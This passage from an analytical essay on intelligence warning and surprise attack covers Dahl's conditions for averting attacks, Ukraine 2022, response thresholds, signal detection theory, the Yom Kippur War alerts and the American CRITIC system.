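Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* extends the comparison to more cases. Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, argues against the view, which he associates with the 9/11 Commission, that the warnings are usually there and the government fails to "connect the dots". On that view, officials lack imagination, neglect the long-range picture, and work in agencies that do not share what they know. Dahl thinks fixing all of these problems would not have prevented the disasters.

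He argues instead that intelligence prevents an attack when two conditions hold together:

1. There is a precise, tactical warning of what the attackers are about to do.
2. The decision-makers who receive it are willing to listen and act.

In his view, a strategic warning is seldom enough because it does not tell a leader what to do. Before al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998, for example, intelligence officials knew that the group was hostile, but they had no warning specific enough to convince leaders to act.

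Dahl's best evidence is a pair of cases from New York. In February 1993 Islamist extremists bombed the World Trade Center. A few months later, the same law enforcement and intelligence agencies, which had not reorganised, stopped a plot to bomb the UN headquarters, a federal building and two tunnels. The FBI had an informant among the plotters and arrested them while they were mixing fuel and fertiliser. According to the Belfer Center brief, the first bombing had pushed the agencies to look for similar groups and made senior officials more willing to listen. These cases are better matched than Pearl Harbor and Midway because the United States was at peace both times, but they do not show whether the informant or the officials' new attitude mattered more.

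Dahl also tested his argument on nine older surprises, from the Korean War to the Iraqi invasion of Kuwait. Herman Reinhold, reviewing *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* for a US Air Force journal, found this part cursory and too focused on the United States. For instance, Dahl treats the 1973 war as an American failure to foresee an attack on Israel and does not examine how Israeli leaders received their own intelligence. Reinhold also asks what American leaders could have done about the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan if they had believed a warning. This is a serious objection, because a theory about what averts attacks needs cases in which the person warned could have averted one.

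Burkett raises a different difficulty. Dahl counts policymakers' acceptance of a warning as the last step that intelligence must complete to succeed. If they reject a warning, he concludes that it was not clear or specific enough and faults the intelligence service. Dahl admits that he may seem to let decision-makers off too easily, but answers that the surprise and the harm are just as great whether or not the intelligence professionals "called it right".

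That is true of the harm, but it does not help decide what to repair. If every rejected warning counts as too vague, no case could ever show a leader at fault. Stalin rejected a report from inside the German Air Ministry, which suggests that the second condition, a receptive leader, can fail by itself. Receptiveness also has to be judged on evidence other than the outcome, because otherwise Nimitz counts as receptive only because he acted. There is some such evidence for New York, where officials' attitudes had changed before they heard of the second plot.

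Strategic warning can also be useful. Barnea cites the Mossad's warning to Israeli leaders, a year before the Iranian revolution, that the Shah would fall. The leaders had no date, but they stockpiled oil. Israel similarly sent extra tanks to the Golan Heights in 1973. Both responses were modest and would have been useful even if the danger had come later than expected. Dahl's claim holds better for arrests, evacuations and full mobilisation, because officials usually need to know whom to arrest, where to evacuate or when to call up the army.

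### The terrorist plots that failed

To find out what successful warnings look like, Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, compiled 176 unsuccessful terrorist plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and October 2010. He used press reports, government statements and court records. He counted an attack as unsuccessful if it did not take place, or if it neither killed anyone it targeted nor caused significant destruction. Of the 176, 103 were planned mainly in the United States or aimed at targets there, and the other 73 were overseas.

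Fifteen attacks failed in execution, the plotters called off nine, and public evidence did not establish why another 24 failed. Someone else stopped the remaining 128. Dahl coded what helped stop each of these, allowing more than one cause per plot.

| What helped to stop the plot | Domestic plots (89) | Overseas plots (39) |
|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
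| Intercepted calls, emails or online posts | 11 | 6 |
| Chance encounters with police or other officers | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence or security operations abroad | 7 | 22 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
| Threats the plotters made in public | 5 | 0 |

Human sources therefore contributed to about three-quarters of the domestic successes. Most of these sources were ordinary. In January 2006, for example, some men took a videotape to a Circuit City electronics shop in New Jersey to have it copied to DVD. An employee saw them on the tape firing what he took to be automatic rifles. He went home unsure what to do, decided it was not his job to judge whether the threat was real, and told his managers and the police the next day. The FBI placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months. The FBI arrested the men in May 2007, when two of them tried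 to buy assault rifles, and charged the group with planning to attack the army base at Fort Dix.

The case of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to blow himself up on the New York subway in 2009, depended more on interception. British officials had intercepted emails to an al-Qaeda facilitator in Pakistan who was also writing to Zazi. Before Zazi left Colorado, he wrote that "the marriage is ready". FBI agents followed him to New York. Police there questioned an imam without telling their federal colleagues, and the imam tipped Zazi off. The FBI learned of this from its wiretap and arrested Zazi sooner than it had planned. President Obama had been receiving briefings on the case since August, and no analyst had to persuade a doubtful superior.

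Dahl concludes that the intelligence needed to stop the next attack has probably not yet been collected, and that the United States should therefore focus on domestic collection and debate how much that would restrict civil liberties. His conclusion goes further than his data support, and he acknowledges that the study selects on the dependent variable. Informants may have been just as common in terrorist cells that went on to attack.

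Several other features of the data favour precise warnings. Police can arrest a plotter only if they know who he is, so stopping a plot almost by definition requires precise information. A measure prompted by strategic warning, such as a locked cockpit door, may persuade someone never to plan a hijacking, which leaves no plot to count. Public records probably also overstate the role of informants relative to interception, because informants testify in court and governments prefer to keep interception secret.

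It is also unclear how many of the plots were dangerous. Dahl counts the Lackawanna Six, a group from near Buffalo who had trained at an al-Qaeda camp, although they were not planning an attack when the FBI arrested them. He cites a 2006 New York University study that found that most cases the government first announced as terrorism turned out in court to have no link to it. The Heritage Foundation's *40 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11* (Carafano and Zuckerman, 2011) lists 40 plots, while Dahl counts 121 over a slightly shorter period, partly because he includes plots abroad and plots that failed for any reason.

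The appendix to Dahl's book extends his list to 227 failed plots, but solving the problem takes a collection of both failed and successful plots, coded by the same rules. Dahl began such a project with Martha Crenshaw and Margaret Wilson at START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* gives the project's scope as 121 plots in the United States and 314 in selected allied countries between 1993 and 2017, including completed attacks. While the work was under way, Dahl said he expected the simplest techniques to prove the most effective. Whether they do depends on how often the same techniques were in use before attacks that succeeded.

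### One warning, five capitals

Levite compared one organisation when it had poor information and when it had good information. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine allows a different comparison, because several governments received much the same warning beforehand and reacted differently.

| Capital | What leaders thought | What they did before the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Russia would invade | Published intelligence, threatened sanctions, sent some weapons, ruled out sending troops to fight |
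| London | Russia would invade | Sent light anti-tank weapons from January |
| Paris | Russia was probably applying pressure | Continued talks with Moscow |
| Berlin | Russia was probably applying pressure | Continued talks; halted approval of a gas pipeline from Russia two days before the invasion |
| Kyiv | A full invasion was unlikely | Urged calm; called up reservists in the last days |

The Ukrainian government was as sceptical as the French and German governments. Barnea writes that it disregarded a warning from the United States and Britain that included the planned date. Gat says that all but one of the Israeli experts he heard also expected no invasion. So a government could receive an accurate and fairly precise tactical warning and still not believe it, which supports Betts's argument.

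But the governments did not all have the same evidence. American intelligence announced the date of the invasion, which Russia then postponed by two days. Gat infers that the information may have come from a senior source in the Russian leadership, but Washington has not said how it knew. Paris and Berlin could see the Russian troops for themselves, but they had to rely heavily on the United States to judge Putin's intentions, and American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had proved false. Some of their disbelief was therefore reasonable, because they could not inspect the American evidence.

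Their politics also mattered. *Bringing Politics Back In*, an article about the Hamas attack, argues that leaders' worldviews and priorities explain when they challenge, discount or ignore a warning. France and Germany had spent years trying to settle the conflict between Russia and Ukraine by negotiation, and an invasion would mean that the policy had failed. The Ukrainian government feared that talk of war would cause panic and wreck the economy. Better intelligence would not have removed these motives.

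Both of Dahl's conditions held in Washington before Russia invaded Ukraine, since the warning was precise and the president believed it. But the United States had ruled out fighting for Ukraine, and the threat of sanctions did not change Putin's mind. Police who know about a plot can arrest the plotters, whereas a government that knows about a planned invasion has to persuade the invader to stop or help the victim resist. Dahl's conditions may be necessary for averting an attack, but they are sufficient only when whoever believes the warning can also stop the attack.

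US intelligence services predicted precisely when and where Russia would attack Ukraine, but they judged poorly what would happen next. The Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* points out that Ukrainian resilience surprised both Russia and the United States. That may help explain why Washington held back heavier weapons, since there is little point in sending them to a country expected to fall within days.

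### How precision and belief affect each other

Precise evidence makes people more willing to believe a warning. In 1962 John McCone, the director of the CIA, thought the Soviet Union would risk putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, but his own experts disagreed. Burkett notes that McCone admitted his judgement had little value until there was hard evidence. Aerial photographs supplied it, and President Kennedy acted within days. If the photographs had come too late, it would have looked as if other officials had ignored a correct warning, when they had been waiting for evidence that a reconnaissance flight could get.

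Taking a threat seriously also helps to produce precise evidence of it, as it did in New York in 1993. Before the 1950 invasion of South Korea, American intelligence collection on Korea stayed thin because officials doubted the threat. A sceptical leader can therefore end up with vague reports, which then seem to justify his scepticism.

This makes it harder to assign blame case by case. When a leader rejects a warning as too vague, that may be a failure of decision or a request for better detection, depending on whether better information would have persuaded him. It probably would not have persuaded Stalin, but seeing the American source material might have persuaded some French and German officials in early 2022. For them, the more useful reform would have been a way to share such material safely. Betts tends to treat rejected warnings as evidence about leaders, while Dahl treats them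 as evidence about intelligence, and each is right about some cases.

The interaction also affects where to spend more money. If a warning works only when it is both precise and believed, improving one helps more when the other is already strong. Suppose intelligence services can supply a precise warning for only 20 per cent of plots, and leaders would believe 80 per cent of those warnings. Then 16 per cent of plots would produce a warning that works. Supplying precise warnings for 30 per cent of plots would raise that figure to 24 per cent, while getting leaders to believe 90 per cent of precise warnings would raise it only to 18 per cent. If the original percentages were reversed, increasing belief would help more. American officials after 2001 were eager to hear about terrorist plots, so Dahl had good reason to recommend more collection there. That advice would have suited Paris and Berlin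 less well in 2022, because they already had an accurate warning and needed a reason to trust it.

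## When waiting is reasonable: false alarms and the cost of acting

A leader can believe a warning and still have good reason to wait, because responses are burdensome and many warnings are false alarms. The third premise of the decision-failure thesis is that warned leaders were wrong not to act. Testing this premise requires comparing the burden of a response with the harm it would probably have prevented.

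### The response threshold

Suppose a response costs C, and suppose it would reduce the loss by L if an attack came. The leader pays C whether or not an attack follows. If the probability of an attack is p, the response saves pL on average, so it is worth making when

p > C / L

The response threshold is C/L, where L is only the loss that the response would avert. L can be small even for a catastrophic attack if the response would barely reduce the damage.

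Take a border where the chance of an attack in any week is 1 per cent. One indicator, say the massing of troops, appears in 80 per cent of the weeks when an attack comes and in 10 per cent of the others. Over 10,000 such weeks there would be 100 attacks, and troops would mass before 80 of them. Troops would also mass in 990 of the 9,900 quiet weeks. The leader would receive 1,070 warnings, of which 80 were true, so the probability of an attack after a warning is about 7.5 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

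(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.075

If a response costs 1 and averts a loss of 25, it is worth making when the chance of an attack is above 4 per cent. The leader should then respond to every warning, even though more than nine in ten will be false. If the same response averts a loss of only 10, the threshold rises to 10 per cent and he should wait.

If the intelligence service halves the indicator's false-alarm rate, from 10 to 5 per cent, the probability of an attack after a warning rises to about 14 per cent. The leader who was right to wait is now right to act, even though his costs and temperament have not changed.

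A historian could easily misjudge the leader who waited. Each time, the leader made the better choice on the information he had. But all 100 attacks would have surprised him, and before 80 of them he would have received a true warning and not acted on it. To the historian, that record would look like strong evidence for the decision-failure thesis.

C and L are costs and losses to the country, and a leader who weighs his own instead will reach a different threshold. The former officer who wrote about the "Warning Paradox" pointed out that acting on a false warning has visible personal consequences. Suppose a minister loses 1 unit of reputation for a false alarm and gains only 5 for averting an attack. He loses the 1 only when the alarm is false, so he breaks even when 5p = 1 − p, and his private threshold is one in six, or about 17 per cent. He will wait when the probability of attack is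 7.5 per cent, even if the country's threshold is 4 per cent. In that case the third premise is true, and better incentives would correct the mistake.

Something similar may have happened before the attacks of September 2001. Jack Davis (2003), in a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, argues that intelligence agencies gave a strategic warning and that officials received and believed it. He reports that some observers called it an "inconvenient warning", which officials accepted but were unwilling to pay for the defences it called for. People had already proposed tougher screening of air passengers and closer cooperation between agencies. The CIA had an interest in this account because it clears the analysts, though Davis allows for hindsight and does not excuse the intelligence agencies for the failure to prepare.

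### Signal detection theory

Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to describe how an observer distinguishes a signal from noise. Evidence tends to be stronger when a signal is present, but the ranges with and without a signal overlap, so some weeks when no attack is coming look more alarming than some weeks before an attack. The observer must choose how strong the evidence has to be before treating the signal as real. Each judgment is then a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct rejection.

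In the theory, two things determine how often each result occurs. Discrimination is how much the evidence differs, on average, between when a signal is present and when there is only noise, relative to how much it varies within each case. The criterion is the strength of evidence at which the observer acts. Lowering the criterion produces more hits but also more false alarms. Only better discrimination can reduce misses and false alarms together.

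The table for the border example shows the difference. Its third row has the same discrimination as the first but a stricter criterion, on the standard assumption that both kinds of evidence follow bell curves of equal width. The net gains are calculated over 10,000 weeks for a leader who responds to every warning.

| | True warnings | False warnings | Chance that a warning is true | Net gain if a response averts 25 | Net gain if a response averts 10 |
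|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original indicator | 80 | 990 | 7.5% | +930 | −270 |
| Better discrimination | 80 | 495 | 14% | +1,425 | +225 |
| Same discrimination, stricter criterion | 68 | 495 | 12% | +1,137 | +117 |

A stricter criterion also makes it worthwhile to respond when a response averts only 10, but it leads analysts to miss 12 more attacks. So a leader who finds himself ignoring warnings can ask his analysts to warn him less often and on stronger evidence, which requires no new spies or satellites.

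How strong the evidence should be before responding depends on how rare attacks are and on how much loss a response causes and prevents. If the chance of attack is 1 per cent before the evidence is considered, and a response prevents 10 times the loss it causes, the evidence should be at least 11 times as likely before an attack as in a quiet week. If the response prevents 25 times the loss it causes, about four times as likely is enough. Massed troops, in the example, are eight times as likely before an attack, so they justify a response in the second case but not in the first.

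Discrimination here means the quality of detection, and the criterion means the decision about when to act. Either can fail while the other is sound. At Pearl Harbor discrimination was poor, because the messages that would have distinguished a raid on Hawaii from an advance to the south were in a code the Americans could not read. Stalin's fault was mainly his criterion. On the night of 21 June 1941 he had a deserter's report that the German attack would begin in the morning, and he still wanted more evidence.

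The match is not perfect, because analysts also apply a criterion when they choose what to report. An intelligence chief who predicts war only when he is nearly certain has set the threshold for his government, perhaps without knowing what a mobilisation costs or what it would save. Under the rule that detection ends when a warning is delivered, his choice counts as part of detection, but better sensors or more agents would not correct it.

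### When an analyst should warn

The threshold formula assumes the analyst must respond now or never, but in practice she can wait for another report. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, David Blum of Johns Hopkins and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell of Stanford work out when she should stop waiting. They build on signal detection theory but do not use its formula for the best criterion, because it requires knowing in advance how often each kind of evidence appears with and without an attack. Instead, their analyst updates her probabilities as each signal arrives, then compares the expected loss from an alert today with that from an alert at each later date, since she may commit resources too soon or leave no time to use them.

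Blum and Paté-Cornell applied the model to the US Navy's war planners in 1941, starting on 27 November. They divided the Pacific into triangles with sides of 648 nautical miles, the distance the Japanese carriers could cover in a day at 27 knots, and moved the carriers across them in half-day steps. The analyst starts out certain that the carriers are at Sasebo, as Washington was at the time. Using officials' papers, they gave a 9.5 per cent chance that the carriers' next target was Oahu and an 85.5 per cent chance that it was Manila Bay.

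Radio silence is then the only signal she gets. The estimated chance of silence was 80 per cent if the carriers were in home waters or on the open ocean far from any target, 50 per cent if they were close to a target, and 20 per cent if they were around the Japanese-held islands of the central Pacific, where radio traffic was normally heavy. Each silent half-day therefore made two explanations more probable. The carriers might still be at home with orders to attack Manila later, which was the only one of the two that the Office of Naval Intelligence considered, or they might be crossing the empty ocean toward Hawaii.

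Even so, the probability of a raid on Hawaii stayed low. On 6 December the model gave a 2.5 per cent chance of an attack on Oahu within seven days. Yet the model's best date for an alert was 2 December, when the chance was too small to show on the graph. The date was that early because the model set the cost of an alert at one hundred-thousandth of the loss from a successful raid. By the simple formula, that ratio justifies an alert once the chance of a raid exceeds 0.001 per cent.

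Most of the result depends on that assumption. Blum and Paté-Cornell say that no document records how the chiefs of the army and navy valued these outcomes, and that they based the figures only on their own "sense of history". If an alert had been one-hundredth as bad as the loss, the threshold would have been 1 per cent. Waiting would then have been right on 5 December, when the model still put the probability of an attack on Oahu within four days at only half of one per cent. Sending the whole fleet to sea, which interrupted training and used up fuel and men's strength, might have come closer to that ratio. The exercise therefore supports easy precautions in Hawaii, such as dispersing aircraft, more strongly than burdensome ones.

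The model also leaves out an important effect of false alarms, which is that they can make superiors less willing to trust later warnings. Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that war will come sooner or later, so that "no alert is ever truly false in this model, only premature". An early alarm incurs the cost of the alert once, and the superior trusts the analyst's next warning as much as before. Davis lists officials' memories of false alarms, along with other demands on their attention and the cost of unnecessary defences, among the reasons why they reject or delay action on sound tactical warnings.

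### The alert of May 1973

In the spring of 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Defence minister Moshe Dayan and chief of staff David Elazar moved to prepare the army for war, in a redeployment called Blue-White. According to *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), a Times of Israel article reposted by QOSHE, Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, disagreed, saying the Arab states knew they were not ready. Egypt's army stood down soon afterwards, and insiders praised Zeira as the general who had kept his nerve. After that, Dayan and Elazar were reluctant to challenge him.

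Betts gives a similar account in a footnote to *Analysis, War, and Decision*. Israeli commanders thought an attack more likely in May than they did in October. Elazar complained that, having been wrong in May, he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. In October, when he was right, he failed to persuade his colleagues. Betts's source was a personal communication from Michael Handel, so the footnote is one scholar's report of what Elazar felt.

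*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), based on the minutes of Israeli government and general staff meetings, disputes the usual story. According to the article, Israel's leaders did not regard war as imminent that spring. They called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem, and their other measures concerned the medium and long term. The government told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer, close to when war broke out, but the army did not follow that directive when the time came. If the article is right, there was less of a false alarm than people later remembered. Officers may still have concluded that Zeira was reliable, because trust depends on what people believe happened.

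They should have drawn almost no lesson from it. If the chance of war in May was 10 per cent, an officer who always said there would be no war had a 90 per cent chance of being right, and an infallible officer was certain to be right. A colleague who thought Zeira equally likely to be either kind of officer should have raised his confidence that Zeira was infallible from 50 to about 53 per cent. Zeira had also been right for the wrong reason. It emerged after the war that the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, had meant to attack in May but had agreed to wait while Syria absorbed new Soviet weapons.

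Repeated false alarms can still be a good reason to discount a warning. If troops mass on the canal every year and then go home, massed troops are weak evidence of war. Zeira defended himself this way before the official inquiry. The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* reports his explanation that an officer who examines such a build-up for the fourth time takes it for a drill.

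That reasoning holds only while the evidence stays the same, and by October it had changed. According to notes posted to Hypothesis, a website where readers annotate articles, Syria had 850 tanks in forward positions on the Golan, up from 250 about six months earlier, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two in May. According to the same notes, Zeira's deputy for research, Aryeh Shalev, reminded Prime Minister Golda Meir before the war that military intelligence had been right in May. If the figures are accurate, he was relying on a precedent that no longer applied.

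The attacker can also choose how many false alarms the victim receives. Each exercise that ends quietly makes the next look more likely to be a false alarm, and it may burden the attacker much less than a call-up burdens the defender. Any threshold based on past frequencies has this weakness. If the border example concerned rainfall or machinery, the 10 per cent would be stable, but an enemy who knows that the defender is counting can deliberately raise it before he strikes.

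### What the Israeli inquiry expected of the chief of staff

Mobilisation mattered so much to Israel because four-fifths of its soldiers were reservists, as Brookings' *Enigma* explains. Planners assumed they would have at least two days' warning to call up the reservists, and in 1972 military intelligence had told them in writing to expect five or six.

That promise changed the calculation, because a leader who expects another warning before it is too late should weigh only the chance of an attack that comes without one. Suppose the chance of war is 20 per cent and the leader is 95 per cent sure that intelligence will give him enough further notice. The chance of being caught unprepared is then 1 per cent, which is below a threshold of 4 per cent, so he should wait. If he ought to be only 50 per cent sure, the chance is 10 per cent and he should mobilise.

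The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), found that there were no grounds for such an absolute promise and that the army had based its defence plans on it. Zeira gave notice of war at about 4.30 a.m. on 6 October, less than ten hours before the attack began.

On 5 October, Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front, although Zeira still thought war extremely unlikely. In INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, Shmuel Even treats this as deliberate risk management, but faults Elazar and Dayan for not properly assessing the risk that the regular army would struggle to hold the line until the reserves arrived. In the formula's terms, they underestimated L. If the regulars could have held on their own, calling up the reserves early would have averted little loss, and waiting would have been sensible when war seemed unlikely.

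Dayan had made a similar choice in September. On the 25th, King Hussein of Jordan secretly told Meir that Syria was ready for war and that Egypt would probably join in, but he gave no date. Dayan thought the king was exaggerating but still ordered the reinforcement of the Golan that Gat credits with helping to save the front. This was a small step compared with a national call-up. Both men could act without believing an attack was coming because the measures they chose were justified even if an attack was unlikely.

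The commission thought Elazar should have gone further. He should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the beginning of that week, to keep Israeli forces in proportion to the enemy's, and a wide one by the morning of 5 October at the latest, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. This goes against the view that only a lack of better information delayed full mobilisation. The commissioners knew how the war had begun, which probably made the risk look larger to them than it had to Elazar. But their argument rests mostly on what Egypt and Syria were able to do, which Israel could see at the time, and a government could write a standard based on enemy capabilities into a pre-agreed trigger.

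They judged the politicians more gently. They concluded that Dayan was not obliged to order precautions beyond those his military advisers recommended, and that Meir deserved credit for ordering full mobilisation on the Saturday morning. That standard makes sense if ministers receive an honest estimate they can compare with a threshold, but Israeli ministers received phrases rather than numbers. According to Ynetnews, Elazar testified that "in our terminology slim chances mean 'will not happen'". An analyst who writes "low probability" may mean 5 per cent, which is high enough to justify many useful measures, but a reader who takes it to mean zero will see no reason to consider them.

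### Warnings that prevent the attack they predict

A warning can also look false because it worked. Avi Shlaim, whom Betts quotes, pointed out that if analysts predict a war and the attacker cancels it because he has lost surprise, the intelligence service's success consists in "the falsification of its predictions". Many Israelis later believed this had happened in May 1973, but the evidence that Sadat had agreed to wait for Syria counts against it, as do the minutes of the meetings.

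The effect on a leader's judgement can be large. In the border example, 80 of 1,070 warnings were true. If a visible response deters half of the planned attacks, there will be only 40 attacks on record after 1,070 warnings, or 3.7 per cent. A leader with a threshold of 4 per cent who relies on these records will conclude that the warnings are not worth acting on and will stop responding. The attacks he had been deterring will then resume, and he will eventually see his mistake in the records, but only after considerable losses.

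The same argument gives analysts an excuse, since they can claim that any alarm not followed by an attack prevented one. Only evidence from the enemy's side can properly test that claim. The Egyptian plans for May 1973 came to light after the war, too late to help Israel judge either Zeira or Elazar. When an alert ends without an attack, governments could learn a good deal by asking whether the enemy had planned one and, if so, why he did not carry it out.

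A long record of correct reassurance is just as hard to interpret. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who retired in 1950 after 47 years. Colleagues had predicted war to him every year, and he had denied it each time. "I was only wrong twice," he said. His two errors were the world wars, and he had been right about 96 per cent of the time.

### The chain as a product

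The argument for spending more on response than on detection looks strongest when the success rates of each step, from detection to response, are multiplied together. Suppose intelligence services detect 90 per cent of planned attacks and deliver 80 per cent of the resulting warnings to someone with authority. Leaders act on 20 per cent of those warnings, and 70 per cent of their responses work. The product of these four figures is the share of attacks averted.

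| | Detected | Delivered | Acted on | Effective | Attacks averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 10% |
| Perfect detection | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 11% |
| Leaders act twice as often | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 20% |

Perfect detection, which no government could achieve, adds one percentage point, while doubling the rate at which leaders act adds ten, because detection is already near its ceiling and action is not. At the starting point, an extra percentage point of action is worth 4.5 times as much as an extra percentage point of detection. Detection would still be the better investment if the same money bought more than 4.5 times as many points there, but the product doesn't include the cost of either improvement.

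It also depends on the four figures being independent, so that one can change without affecting the others. Betts directly contradicts this when he claims that analysis and decision are "interactive rather than sequential". Dahl found that leaders act more readily on precise warnings. Suppose new sources raise detection from 0.9 to 0.95 and halve the number of false alarms, and leaders who now trust the warnings act on 40 per cent of them. The system then averts 21 per cent of attacks. Someone looking at the four figures would credit nearly all of the gain to the leaders, even though the government had spent the money on detection.

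The figures for action and effectiveness are also linked. Leaders who wait for near certainty will act on the best warnings but late, as Israel did when it mobilised on the morning of the attack. Pressing them to act sooner may raise both figures, but it may also exhaust the people who respond and make each response less effective. Davis observes that attackers learn from past attempts how to achieve surprise, so a victim known to respond to every warning gives them more reason to hide their preparations.

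The product has another defect, which would remain even if its factors were independent. It counts only planned attacks, but leaders also receive warnings when nobody is planning one. On the border with 1,070 warnings, a leader who responds to 20 per cent of them at random makes 214 responses. Doubling that rate adds another 214, of which 16 are to real attacks. If each response costs 1 and each of those 16 averts a loss of 25, the extra responses save 400 and cost 214. If each of the 16 averts a loss of 10, they save 160 at the same cost, and the country is worse off. A low rate of action may therefore reflect bad leadership or be the right response to poor evidence, and the product is the same in both cases.

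Surprise attacks are a reason to spend on improving leaders' decisions only where warnings were already strong enough to justify acting and leaders still did not act. Stalin's refusal to let his frontier troops man their positions is such a case. The inaction of Israeli ministers is not, because they had been told that war was very unlikely.

A government can also reduce its losses without relying on the chain. Davis reports an argument among intelligence scholars that a government which is well prepared but gets no specific warning limits the damage better than one which is warned but unprepared. He compares this to a householder who fits good locks because he cannot know which night the burglar will come. Such readiness has a cost every week, so the threshold formula applies with the ordinary weekly probability of attack in place of the probability after a warning. On a border with a 1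 per cent weekly chance of attack, a standing defence that reduces the loss from an attack by 25 justifies a cost of up to 0.25 a week. Once that defence is in place, there is less loss for an emergency response to prevent, so the threshold for that response rises and the leader can reasonably wait for better evidence than an unprepared leader could.

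## Whether a response can be made binding in advance

If leaders have a warning strong enough to justify acting and still wait, better intelligence will not help them. A government could instead settle beforehand who will respond, with what, and under what obligation. Roberta Wohlstetter came close to this idea in her study of Pearl Harbor. She argued that because governments cannot count on certainty, they should arrange in advance actions that are right and feasible when signals are ambiguous and that they can repeat after false alarms. These conditions rule out many responses. A pre-emptive strike is right only if an attack really is coming. A general mobilisation may be right, but no country can repeat it every time its neighbour holds an exercise.

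In the winter of 1939–40, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. Grabo points out that the warnings were valid when issued, and that some came from the deputy head of German military intelligence. But each time no attack followed, the next warning became harder to believe, and neither the French nor the Dutch alerted their forces for the attack of 10 May 1940.

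The American bomber force adopted the kind of response Wohlstetter wanted. Her husband Albert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation had proposed the procedure in the 1950s. Bombers could take off on an uncertain warning, fly to a point outside Soviet territory, and turn back unless ordered to go on. A commander who launched them risked wasting fuel and causing accidents rather than starting a war. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show a Soviet missile attack. Bomber crews started their engines, then shut them down after officers found no sign of an attack in the data from the sensors themselves.

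### Authority, means and duty

An obligated recipient has the authority to order a response, the means to carry it out, and a duty, once warned, to act or justify not acting. People often have only one or two of these. Soviet frontier commanders in June 1941 had troops and aircraft at hand but no permission to move them. The Czechoslovak government in 1968 had the authority to order resistance but no army that could have stopped the Soviet invasion. In 1973 the Israeli chief of staff had a duty but not the full authority. The Agranat Commission blamed him for not recommending mobilisation, which only ministers could approve. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, had the authority and the means, but the commission held that he had no duty to order more than his military advisers recommended.

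It can be hard to judge whether a government has the means to respond to a warning. In October 1990 an American National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the intelligence agencies, predicted that "Yugoslavia will cease to function as a federal state within one year." War began the following June. *CIA Support to Policymakers*, by Treverton and Miles, examines why policymakers ignored the estimate. The estimate's drafters saw little that Washington could do to hold the country together, and a busy official could take that as a reason to do nothing. But officials could have planned for refugees or peacekeepers even if they could not save the federation, and no rule required them to look for such options.

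Leaders could be required to respond to a warning without being required to act on it. Under a rule proposed in a 2012 column posted by Small Wars Journal, policymakers would either change their policies after a warning or acknowledge why they are not doing so. A leader could still wait, and sometimes should, but he could not leave the warning unanswered, and the analysts would learn from his reply what evidence would have changed his mind. The rule works only if he is accountable to somebody. A general answers to a minister, but a president answers to legislators and voters, most of whom are not allowed to read the warning.

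A duty to respond also presupposes agreement on what counts as a warning. In *The Warning Renaissance*, Proctor (2024) finds surprisingly little consensus on this inside the American intelligence agencies. Grabo writes that intelligence services rarely issue one clear-cut warning. They send a series of reports and estimates, so a leader may not notice when he has been warned. The duty therefore needs a formal, dated notice to trigger it.

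### What the United States built for the people who warn

American officials worked hard on delivering warnings, but messages still moved slowly. Within weeks of the North Korean invasion in 1950, an interagency Watch Committee was meeting at least weekly to review signs of attack. NSA's *Did Anyone Tell the President?* reports that during the Suez crisis of 1956, the director of the National Security Agency issued an alert that did not leave the building for seven hours. A study of a 1957 crisis between Turkey and Syria found that critical reports took nine and a half hours on average to reach intelligence users in Washington, and often more than a day to reach the White House.

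The remedy was CRITIC, a procedure for urgent messages that began on 21 July 1958. A reporter in the field who learned something that might need the president's immediate attention put the word CRITIC at the head of the message, which then went at once to the main intelligence agencies and to the Strategic and Tactical Air Commands. Headquarters in Washington evaluated the message before passing it to the White House, because a field reporter might have only one piece of a pattern. Tidwell, in *Notes on the Critic System*, reports that the average time fell to about an hour and a half in the first few months and to an hour or less by the end of the first year, against a goal of ten minutes. Engineers later installed a device that recognised a set combination of letters and kept the line to Washington clear of everything else until the message had passed.

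People still had to learn to use the system. One reporter addressed a message to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Twining. Staff woke the general in the middle of the night, and nobody else could have the message until he released it.

All the instructions were for senders. The National Security Council's draft directive of July 1958 (National Security Council, 1958) made the secretary of defense responsible for the communications and the Director of Central Intelligence responsible for defining what was critical. It did not require the president or anyone else to act on a message, or even to acknowledge it. A later CIA document on the procedure covers automatic override of other traffic and delivery within ten minutes. The Strategic Air Command came closest to being a recipient that had to act, because its crews had standing orders for an alert.

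NSA's history concludes that the system has given every president since Eisenhower timely warning of crises. That is too generous, since American intelligence did not foresee the 1973 war, and the system can deliver a warning quickly only after someone has written it.

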